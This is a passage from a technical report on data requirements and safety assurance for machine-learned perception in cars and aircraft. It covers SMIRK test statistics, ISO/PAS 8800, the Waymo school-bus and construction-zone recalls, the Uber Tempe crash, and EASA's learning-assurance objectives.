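The increase in misses varied greatly between pedestrian figures. With the filter, the number of images in which SMIRK missed the construction worker rose from 54 to 2,600, out of about 69,000. For the businesswoman, it rose only from 74 to 87. The filter probably rejected the construction worker because he looked unlike anyone in the training data. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so later frames cannot correct the mistake. The overall miss rate was still within the 7% limit, so checking that rate alone did not reveal the difference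 between figures.

Another requirement is that SMIRK must miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in 99% of five-frame sequences. In the final test, SMIRK had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, more than the 1% this wording allows. Borg and colleagues counted the requirement as met because their results table uses a limit of 3%. They also list it as unrelated to the data requirements, although repeated misses are a likely result when a type of person is missing from the training data.

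The whole system then braked in all 25 simulated test encounters with pedestrians, four of which involved the construction worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two encounters that began with the pedestrian only 15 and 20 metres away. Better training data would not have prevented those collisions, because SMIRK had already braked at the first opportunity.

The safety case states that SMIRK handles only upright people, not those sitting or lying on the road. The manufacturer of a real car could not rule out such people the way it could rule out snowy roads, because people can fall or crouch on the roads the car uses. It would need either training data that includes them or another system that reacts to them.

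### How much a test can prove

Four successful encounters with a construction worker are weak evidence that a system will always brake for one. If a detector's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that it misses nobody in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, its miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in a million with the same confidence, it would have to find 3 million pedestrians without a miss.

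The trials must be independent, so 3,000 images of 300 people count as roughly 300 trials, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. SMIRK's final test used 208,884 images but only three human figures, so it reveals little about how the detector would respond to other people. The limit also applies only to the mixture of people in the test. If the 3,000 pedestrians include three who are crouching, and the detector finds all three, its miss rate for crouching people could still be as high as 63%. (The exact formula gives this figure, because 3/*n* works only for large *n*.)

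Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled frames it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough. They assumed one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres for human drivers and required the automated car to be ten times safer. Even with their most favourable assumptions, the test needed 1.5 trillion frames without a fatal error, and labelling them would cost more than a trillion euros.

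Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million frames, because each could have a much higher failure rate. With a correlation of just 0.01 between their failures, the number rises to about 37 billion. Gottschalk's team measured correlations around 60 times higher. Proving that a correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system.

Wrong test labels weaken the evidence further. Suppose annotators left 10% of objects unlabelled, and the detector misses half of those. It misses 2% of the labelled objects, so the test reports a miss rate of 2%. The true rate is

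0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%

The formula 3/*n* does not account for labelling mistakes, so more test data with the same mistakes would only make developers more confident in the wrong figure.

### Can data requirements provide assurance?

A component can behave unsafely even if its training dataset meets every requirement. Two training runs on the same data can produce different detectors, and the National Academies point out that data are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can collect every possible input. Some engineers conclude that assurance should rely on tests of the finished component or on limits built into the rest of the vehicle, and aviation regulators disagree about a similar question.

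Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that the field has wrongly shifted its attention from using AI safely to making AI itself safe. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* supports this view by arguing that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, so engineers also need to understand how critical components work internally, which is infeasible for learned components. It recommends trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered.

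There is a strong argument against relying on data requirements alone. A guard that brakes for anything the lidar measures above the road surface needs no examples of crouching people, so it could stop for someone the camera detector has never learned to recognise. But it would also brake for a drifting plastic bag. To avoid that, designers might let it act only at short range, and the car would then depend on the camera detector to brake in time at higher speeds.

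Safeguards can have data defects too. SMIRK used a learned anomaly filter to guard against false alarms, but the filter made the system miss more construction workers. The National Academies note that a check on whether a car is still within its operational design domain may also rely on learned perception, and so make mistakes.

Data requirements are still needed when the finished component is tested, because the result depends on who appears in the test data and whether the labels are right. Checking the test data against these requirements cannot prove that a detector is safe, but it can show that the test could not have revealed a particular danger.

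A good guard also reduces how much testing the detector needs. Suppose the car is allowed to fail to respond to at most 1 pedestrian in a million. If the guard fails for only 1 in 1,000 of the people the detector misses, the detector can miss up to 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that it meets this limit takes 3,000 independent pedestrians instead of 3 million.

It is hard to show that the guard works for the people the detector misses. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes encounters with about 3,000 such people, and at the detector's miss rate, developers would have to record 3 million pedestrians to find that many by chance. They can instead stage the encounters with dummies that crouch or lie in the road, but they need to know which kinds of people the dummies should represent, and they can use dataset analysis to decide where to start.

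## Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800 and the Waymo school bus case

Carmakers have three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to guide their work on data. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even when nothing malfunctions. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to components that use AI. The table shows how they apply to a car that drives past a stopped school bus.

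| Document | Subject | Possible reason for passing the bus |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | A camera cable has come loose |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance without a fault | Low sun hides the bus's flashing lights from a working camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components | The detector learned from too few buses with their stop arm out |

The last example also falls under ISO 21448, but ISO/PAS 8800 adds a method for tracing such a weakness to the data and setting requirements to prevent it. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as AI that improves an engine controller's performance and needs no awareness of the road. The older standards still cover hazard analysis, because engineers do it for the whole vehicle.

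ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how good a component must be. According to its introduction, uses of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for such detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own safety argument. Conformity is voluntary, and ISO already lists the document for revision.

Governments set the binding rules. UN negotiators have drawn up a global automated-driving regulation that relies on a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and recall the vehicles. These defect reports contain much of the public evidence about Waymo's failures.

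### The dataset lifecycle

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers specify, build and check a dataset much as they would any other part of the car. The lifecycle has six stages:

1. Requirements: derive what the data must contain from the component's safety requirements and its operational design domain.
2. Design: decide where the data will come from and what to record about each example.
3. Implementation: collect, clean and label the data.
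4. Verification: check that the dataset meets its written requirements.
5. Validation: check that it suits its intended use.
6. Maintenance: update it as conditions change.

During the first three stages, developers also analyse how the dataset could cause harm and add requirements to address any weaknesses they find. If nobody wrote a requirement for images of buses at dawn, a dataset without them passes verification but should fail validation for a car that drives during the morning school run.

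The document also names nine properties that a dataset should have, and the table gives an example of how a stop-sign dataset could fail on each. The examples for completeness and independence are based on *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm.

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Many boxes sit to one side of the sign |
| Completeness | There are no night images, although the car drives at night |
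| Correctness | Some stop signs have another sign's label |
| Independence | Neighbouring video frames are in both the training and test sets |
| Integrity | A file transfer damaged some images |
| Representativeness | Most images show country roads, but the car works in cities |
| Temporality | The images are older than the current sign design |
| Traceability | Nobody knows which instructions the annotators followed |
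| Verifiability | A requirement asks for "enough" rain, which nobody can check |

Developers can address a property of a dataset without achieving it. The Qualcomm paper lists correctness among the properties that the KITTI dataset explicitly addresses, but Penquitt and colleagues found many unlabelled objects in it.

### The BSI stop-sign example

A month after ISO/PAS 8800 came out, the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued a worked example, Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025). It uses the same stop-sign detector as Paterson and colleagues. The detector must find signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames.

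Under two more safety requirements, the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position and must seldom report a sign that isn't there. The second requirement is unclearly worded, but it appears to mean that the detector must be right in more than 99% of frames without a stop sign. At 30 frames per second, a detector that only just met this limit could report a false sign about every three seconds, so the car would have to wait for several detections before braking.

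Hawkins groups the data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness instead of under the nine properties. The developers in the example start with about 52,000 images from German roads, covering 43 types of sign.

| Data requirement | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's camera | Use images from a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution |
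| All signs are ones found on British roads | Remove signs that do not apply in Britain |
| Boxes enclose the whole sign, including hidden parts | Train the annotators and check random samples |
| Every British sign has the same number of examples | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer speed limit signs |
| The data include every viable combination of six conditions | Add artificial fog, glare and rain |

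Some of these measures fall short of the requirement. Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones, and Britain's regulations cover far more than 43 signs. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the numbers by redefining a class. This is harmless if the car responds to every wildlife warning the same way, but merging signs that call for different actions would hide a gap. Two cameras with the same resolution can also differ in viewing angle and mounting height.

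The requirement calls for every combination of the six conditions, up to 1,728 in all, and Hawkins describes completeness as covering the relevant features for all classes of sign. If every combination were viable, one image per combination for each of the 43 signs would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset. Pairwise coverage would be a more realistic target.

Data with equal numbers of each sign does not reflect how often a car encounters them, and Hawkins does not want the final test data balanced this way. People outside the development team create that test set and add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

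The chosen model keeps the required average precision until the artificial haze reaches 0.5 on its scale. Developers would still have to work out the corresponding visibility in metres. The car would also need a way to recognise thicker fog so that it could stop relying on the detector.

### 10,000 images and 70% occlusion

The Qualcomm paper's sample data requirements include the 10,000 annotated images for training and validating a network that labels every pixel, the 70% limit on how much of a labelled pedestrian may be hidden, and a test set of at least 2,200 real frames.

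In the paper's worked example, reviewers trace the minimum of 10,000 annotated images to a requirement on the AI system and confirm that the number is statistically adequate. But the example includes neither that requirement nor a calculation, so it doesn't link the number to a risk. The test cases check only the number of images, so a dataset of 11,000 passes and one of 9,000 fails, whatever the images show.

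Developers can calculate how many test examples they need from the miss rate they permit. Suppose the detector may miss at most 1% of half-hidden pedestrians. By the formula 3/*n*, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 independent examples without a miss. If 1 in 200 images from ordinary driving shows such a pedestrian, developers would need about 60,000 images. The paper's 2,200 frames could come from less than four minutes of video at 10 frames per second, and would then contain very few independent examples.

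No such formula gives the required size of a training set. Developers have to train the detector on increasing amounts of data until it meets its required limits in every condition that matters. A figure of 10,000 could come from such an experiment, but it would apply only to that network and that mixture of images.

The 70% limit exists because annotators can't reliably draw a box around someone who is almost entirely hidden. If images of people who are more than 70% hidden stay in the training set without labels, standard training treats those people as background. If developers remove the images, the detector isn't trained on such cases. If the limit also applies to the test set, the miss rate doesn't count these people.

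The limit matters little when someone walks straight out from behind a van. At 1.5 metres per second, a person half a metre wide goes from fully hidden to 30% visible in a tenth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. The danger is greater when a child waits behind a parked car with only the top of their head showing. The child may stay more than 70% hidden for several seconds, and a car that recognised them could slow down before they moved.

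Developers can mark such people as areas to ignore, so that training does not penalise the detector for finding them. They can then report the miss rate separately for people who are, for instance, 50 to 70% and 70 to 90% hidden. The paper's boundary tests pass a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden and reject one who is 70.1% hidden, although no annotator could see the difference.

### Waymo and Austin's school buses

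Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its red signals, and stay stopped. Cameras on Austin Independent School District buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August 19, 2025, the first day of school, and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

On September 22, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus and halted, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, close to students who were getting off. In response, NHTSA opened a federal investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

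Waymo's engineers found a cause the same month. The company describes it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the path.

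By this account, the cars recognised and responded to the buses, but then made a wrong prediction and a wrong decision. If the predictor was a learned component, new training data could have changed its behaviour, as could a different network or threshold. The report does not mention training data, and its field for the cause is blank.

The older feature had not caused this fault until the new release changed the predictions it used. Replaying recorded school bus stops as test data before the release might have revealed the problem, provided the test checked that the car stayed still until the stop arm retracted.

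Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by the same date, so some of those violations probably had another cause.

### The recall and its aftermath

Waymo installed its fix between November 5 and 17. On November 20, Austin ISD complained in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that five of the 19 violations had happened after Waymo assured it on November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road when the car drove on. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating for about four hours every morning and afternoon.

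Those five violations do not prove that the fix failed, because the last happened on or before November 14, when some cars may still have had the old software. Waymo refused to suspend service and said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On December 10, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

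Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on buses' light patterns in various conditions, according to a statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. This is the strongest public hint of a gap in Waymo's data, since the company probably wanted its system to recognise the patterns better. But the recordings could equally have been for testing, and fixing the prediction fault described in the recall report would not have required them.

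The violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, opened its own inquiry on January 23.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these violations. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students. The weather was clear, the bus's red lights were flashing, and both of its stop arms were out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers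 also passed the bus during the same stop.

The question suggests that the car's software was uncertain in classifying the scene, although Waymo may have programmed its cars to send such questions in these situations. The car had already taken the safe action, and one wrong answer from a person reversed it. More training data might have made the question unnecessary. Even if the classification remained uncertain, a design change could have prevented the violation, such as a rule that the car remains stopped until a second worker agrees. If a company also uses such answers to label its recordings, a mistaken "No" becomes a label error.

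Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's software fix had worked. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

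Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened in the first few months after the fix. NHTSA's count shows that the cars still passed stopped buses, but not that they did so as often as before. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, whereas the later incidents could have come from a much longer period. To compare the rates, investigators need the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period.

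### Violations and injuries

None of the Austin violations caused a collision. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported that November. That is a large benefit, measured over far more driving than the school bus cases involved.

However, an overall crash rate is a poor measure of behaviour around school buses, because these encounters make up a small part of all driving and a car can pass many stopped buses before a child is in its path. Waymo says it is also safer than human drivers around school buses. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cites thousands of safe school bus encounters every week and more than 10,000 violations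 a year by human drivers in Austin before the district reduced them.

These figures do not show whether Waymo's cars were better than human drivers, because neither side has published the cars' share of the vehicles that met stopped buses. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, 10,000 violations are roughly 280 a week. Waymo averaged 1.5 a week, according to the district's letter, or about 0.5% of that. Its cars were therefore better than human drivers only if their share of those vehicles was above about 0.5%.

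A Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. She ran into the street from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo estimates from its own model that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

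If the car detected her that early, the detector's training probably didn't cause the collision. Waymo compared the car with a human driver also travelling at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have gone more slowly past a school at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools, including whether they keep to the speed limits.

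### Floods, closed lanes and the Tempe crash

Waymo's other recalls in 2026 involved several kinds of failure. In a recognition failure, the system misperceives its surroundings. In a decision failure, it perceives them correctly but chooses the wrong action. In a design failure, it lacks a function it needs or allows a single mistake to become dangerous.

The flood recall came from a decision failure. On April 20, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, but drove in at reduced speed. More training images of floods would not have helped, because the car had already identified the danger. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, it narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

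The closed-lane recalls are the most likely to involve training data. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing freeway ramps and drove into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The remedy for 3,871 vehicles included better recognition of construction zones, which could mean retraining on new examples.

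Waymo finished installing that update on June 29. From October 1 to November 9, its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's article on the next recall, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. In eight cases, the cars misread closures marked by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Training that covered the first incidents but too few other kinds of closure would produce this pattern, but so could a faulty rule for weighing one hazard against another.

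California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide. It filed a second recall at the same time, which The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also describes. In May, a car had recognised the signal of a police officer directing traffic and correctly stopped. When passing vehicles hid the officer, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle.

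The best-known death involving an automated car had several causes. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was still more than 100 metres away. With a half-second reaction time and firm braking, it could have stopped in about 37 metres.

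But the system kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognize that she was crossing. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification steadier. But the design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it delayed emergency action for one second to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brake during automated driving. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

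| Event | What the system did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Drove on to avoid blocking the bus | Decision |
| School bus, January 12, 2026 | Followed a wrong answer from a remote worker | Design and human error |
| San Antonio flood, 2026 | Detected the water and drove in slowly | Decision |
| Phoenix ramps, 2026 | Drove past closure signs | Recognition |
| Bay Area lanes, 2026 | Drove between cones | Recognition, decision or both |
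| Police officer, 2026 | Stopped obeying when the officer was hidden | Design |
| Tempe, 2018 | Kept changing a pedestrian's class | Recognition and design |

### Why public records seldom identify training data

The cause field is blank in all three recall reports, which cover school buses, floods and construction zones. The reports describe what the cars did and what Waymo changed, which is enough for a regulator to judge whether a recall is under way. But they do not show whether the developers added examples, corrected labels, rewrote a rule or moved a threshold, any of which could be called a "software update".

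The NTSB can investigate in more depth, as it did in Tempe. In January 2026, it expected the school bus inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, so it may determine the probable cause in early 2027.

To establish whether training data caused a failure like the one in Phoenix, investigators would first run the original recordings through the old software and check whether the detector missed the closure signs. They would then count similar signs in the training set and inspect their labels. Next, they would retrain the same network several times on both the old data and the changed data, keeping everything else the same, and test each version on closures that were not in its training set. If the misses disappeared only with the changed data, the data would be the likely cause.

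Normally, only the developer has everything needed for this test. A company that followed ISO/PAS 8800 should have much of it on file, because the document requires developers to trace data requirements to safety requirements and to plan how to collect field data. But those records are not public, and a US recall report does not have to include them.

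## Aircraft: learning assurance and its data objectives

An aircraft maker has to give its regulator evidence before a new system can enter service, so people outside the company can ask how it collected and labelled its data. EASA has set out what it expects under an approach it calls learning assurance, which means planned work to show that a trained model does what it should, performs well enough and handles new inputs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that this approach is needed because development is now based on data instead of requirements, and older standards such as DO-178, which covers aircraft software, are insufficient for that.

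### Design assurance levels

The amount of evidence required depends on the worst thing a failure could cause. Engineers give each part a design assurance level from A to E. The table shows the usual limits for large aeroplanes.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
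| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | None | No limit |

Software mistakes are systematic, so engineers cannot calculate such a rate for them. The level instead determines how strictly they must develop and check the software. The current version of DO-178 has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A.

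A network that suggests a cruising level might be level D if the worst result of bad advice is wasted fuel. A runway detector that steers an automatic landing could contribute to a crash, so it would probably be level A or B unless an independent system caught its errors.

Besides the letters, which describe how bad a failure could be, EASA uses numbered levels to describe the AI's role. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI works in a team with them, and Level 3 AI is advanced automation with little or no human intervention.

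### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw development as a V. On the way down, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems and parts. On the way up, they test the parts and then the systems against those requirements. EASA adds a second V for learned components, which makes a W:

1. Derive requirements for the component and its data from those for the system.
2. Collect, label and prepare the data.
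3. Choose a model and a training method, and train the model.
4. Test the trained model on data kept aside for the purpose.
5. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
6. Test it again, because the conversion can change its answers.
7. Check the data and the learning process independently.
8. Test the component within the system, as for conventional software.

In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, describes the independent check as a final gate before conventional testing resumes. Developers may repeat parts of the W-shaped process many times, for instance to collect more images after a weak test result.

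### The data objectives

Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) divides the data work into numbered objectives. The table gives the main ones, with invented examples for a runway detector.

| Step | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements (DA-04) | Write checkable requirements for the data | Labels place each runway corner within two pixels |
| Collection (DM-01) | Choose sources that match the operational design domain | Include runways in desert, snow and cities |
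| Labelling (DM-02) | Make sure the labels meet the requirements, even if a supplier made them | Check samples of the supplier's corners |
| Preparation (DM-03 to DM-05) | Define and document all cleaning and conversion | Convert every altitude to feet |
| Allocation (DM-06) | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets | Put each airport in only one set |
| Verification (DM-07) | Check the data against the requirements at every step | Count the approaches made in low sun |

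The written requirements must address the data's relevance, origin, accuracy, resolution, labelling, completeness and representativeness. They must also state how developers will protect the data from corruption and how independent the three sets must be.

Filling in missing values during data preparation, as EASA suggests doing, generally with the dataset's average, can introduce errors. Suppose a radar track of a descending aircraft lacks one point near 3,000 feet, and the average altitude in the dataset is 20,000 feet. The filled-in value would be an inlier, a plausible-looking error that EASA tells developers to find and remove in the same guidance. Interpolating between the neighbouring points would be safer.

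EASA accepts that developers seldom have reliable information about how often events occur in operation, so each case needs expert judgement. One method it describes reduces the data to two or three dimensions and plots it so that experts can look for clusters and empty regions. This can reveal a missing combination of altitude and speed, but a plot of thousands of images cannot show that none contains a closed runway unless the reduction preserves the difference between closed and open runways.

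EASA lists statistical tests for checking the representativeness of simple quantities such as altitude. For images, it describes a function that should give a high probability to datasets from the intended conditions and a low probability to others. Developers can check such a function without labels, but they need examples of unsuitable data to do so. EASA also wants developers to consider differences among users, such as their accents when a component interprets speech.

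Traceability means developers can follow each dataset back to its source and repeat every operation on it. For safety-related uses, the test set must be independent of the training and validation sets and share no data points with them. For low-criticality uses, EASA may accept a limited overlap.

Under correctness, EASA lists six sources of error and bias:

- errors already in the source, such as wrong or missing database entries
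- errors from sensors, for example when the camera used in development differs from the one on the aircraft
- collection from a single source
- sampling, when developers use only part of the source data
- cleaning, including the removal of values that people or tools wrongly took for outliers
- labelling, especially by hand

EASA set up MLEAP, a two-year research project, to find practical methods for this work, covering data completeness and representativeness, performance on new data, and robustness. Issue 2 relied on the project's interim results, with more expected from its final report. But MLEAP found no direct measure of completeness or representativeness, and EASA acknowledges in its slides on the project that these issues often go unaddressed. A developer can therefore meet the verification objective only by combining several indirect methods and justifying the choice.

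### From guidance to rules

Issue 2 is guidance, and EASA is now turning its ideas into rules. EASA's notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The rulemaking's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that EASA based it on Issue 2, so the 2024 data objectives remain a reasonable guide to what the rules will require.

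EASA still needs a second proposal to link the specifications to the rules for particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design. Comments on the first proposal closed in early 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had not yet published its replies to those comments or the second proposal as of September.

EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper* in June 2026, with comments due by August 12. Its announcement lists three additions: Level 3 automation, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules), and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) (EASA, 2026). The announcement mentions no change to the data objectives. Reinforcement learning would shift much of the data problem to the simulator, because the model usually learns from situations the simulator generates. If the simulator never produces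 gusts during landing, the model gets no practice handling them.

Industry is writing a companion standard through EUROCAE, a European organisation for aviation standards, and SAE International. EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983. As of October 27, 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

That date has already slipped. As of August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish in June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their slides for a meeting with US regulators. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and a second was due in March 2026. EUROCAE now expects the supporting examples in June 2027.

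The first edition will cover models trained on labelled examples and frozen before use, but not in components that the safety analysis assigns to level A or B. In practice this leaves levels C and D, since level E has no safety effect. A cruise-level adviser could qualify, and so might a runway detector that only gives pilots an extra cue, but a detector that controls a landing by itself probably could not.

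### Evidence about the finished model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on evidence about the finished model. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates models that developers freeze before release from those that keep learning in service. A frozen model is fixed software, so engineers can test what it does without judging how developers built it.

Even excellent data do not establish that a particular detector is safe, because training runs on the same data can produce different models. A company could also document every step and still produce a poor model.

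EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. The main reason to agree is that tests cover few of the possible inputs, so engineers need some ground for believing that results will carry over to the rest. EASA asks for a mathematical limit on the difference between the error in development and the error in service. One such limit is

*G* < √[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*]

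Here *G* is the difference, *N* the number of training examples, δ the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and *d* a measure of how many different patterns the type of model can fit. With a million examples, δ at 1% and *d* at 1,000, the limit is about 9 percentage points. If *d* is a million, which is plausible for a large network, the limit is 83 points, which is too loose to be of much use.

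EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests deriving them from test results for now. Limits derived this way don't vary with the size of the model, but they depend on whether the test data resemble the data encountered in operation and are correctly labelled. Evidence about the finished model therefore also depends on meeting the data requirements, at least for the test set.

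The disagreement matters most for the training data. If a good independent test covers a condition thoroughly, the FAA's approach will find a training data gap that affects it, because the gap will cause errors in the test. But when a condition is too rare to test properly, the training data may provide some of the only evidence that the model has learned it. Many conditions will be that rare at level A, where the acceptable failure rate is one in a billion flight hours.

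The draft joint standard combines both views. SAE International and EUROCAE told the FAA meeting that their approach is based on performance, and that a deployed model is software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The draft also sets objectives for the development process. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to work on harmonising how they approve advanced technologies, but AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) does not mention evidence for learned components.

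### Networks that copy a known model

Data problems are easiest to solve when a correct answer already exists for every input. The cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, approximates a known model. Suppose such a network takes three inputs (weight, wind and temperature) and developers divide each into 100 values. This gives a million combinations, and a computer can calculate the right answer for all of them. Developers can then easily fill any gap in the dataset.

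A larger example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that look up their advice in a table computed in advance. In a version for drones, the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a set of 45 small neural networks that approximates it takes less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used a solver to prove that some of these networks obey certain safety rules for every input in a stated range, including values between the table's entries. The solver also found inputs for which other expected properties failed.

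EASA recognises this difference in its rules for test data. Ideally, developers collect test data from the real world and add simulated data where appropriate, such as for flight at the edge of an aircraft's capabilities. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for an existing model, and allows their test data to come entirely from a high-fidelity version of that model.

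The exception depends on the accuracy of the original model. If an aircraft's performance model overestimates its rate of climb, the network learns the same error, and a test set generated by that model will not reveal it. In the simulations for VerticalCAS, the experimental system described earlier, the intruder aircraft always flew level. New simulations could fill every empty cell in that team's count and still not include a climbing intruder. Developers still need flight data to check the original model, though far less than they would need to train a network from scratch.

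### Runways seen through a camera

No table lists the correct answer for every possible view of a runway. Paint wears off, snow hides the edges, and a motorway beside an airport can look like a runway. Real images are expensive because someone has to fly the approaches, and collecting them in bad conditions can be dangerous.

For the Landing Approach Runway Detection dataset (*LARD*), Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) used Google Earth Studio to generate views that a pilot would have on approach. They defined the operational design domain partly as a cone of positions in front of the runway, with limits on the aircraft's pitch, roll and heading. The cone extends up to 3 nautical miles from the runway and 4 degrees to either side. The main task also assumes clear daylight, a fully visible runway and standard painted stripes.

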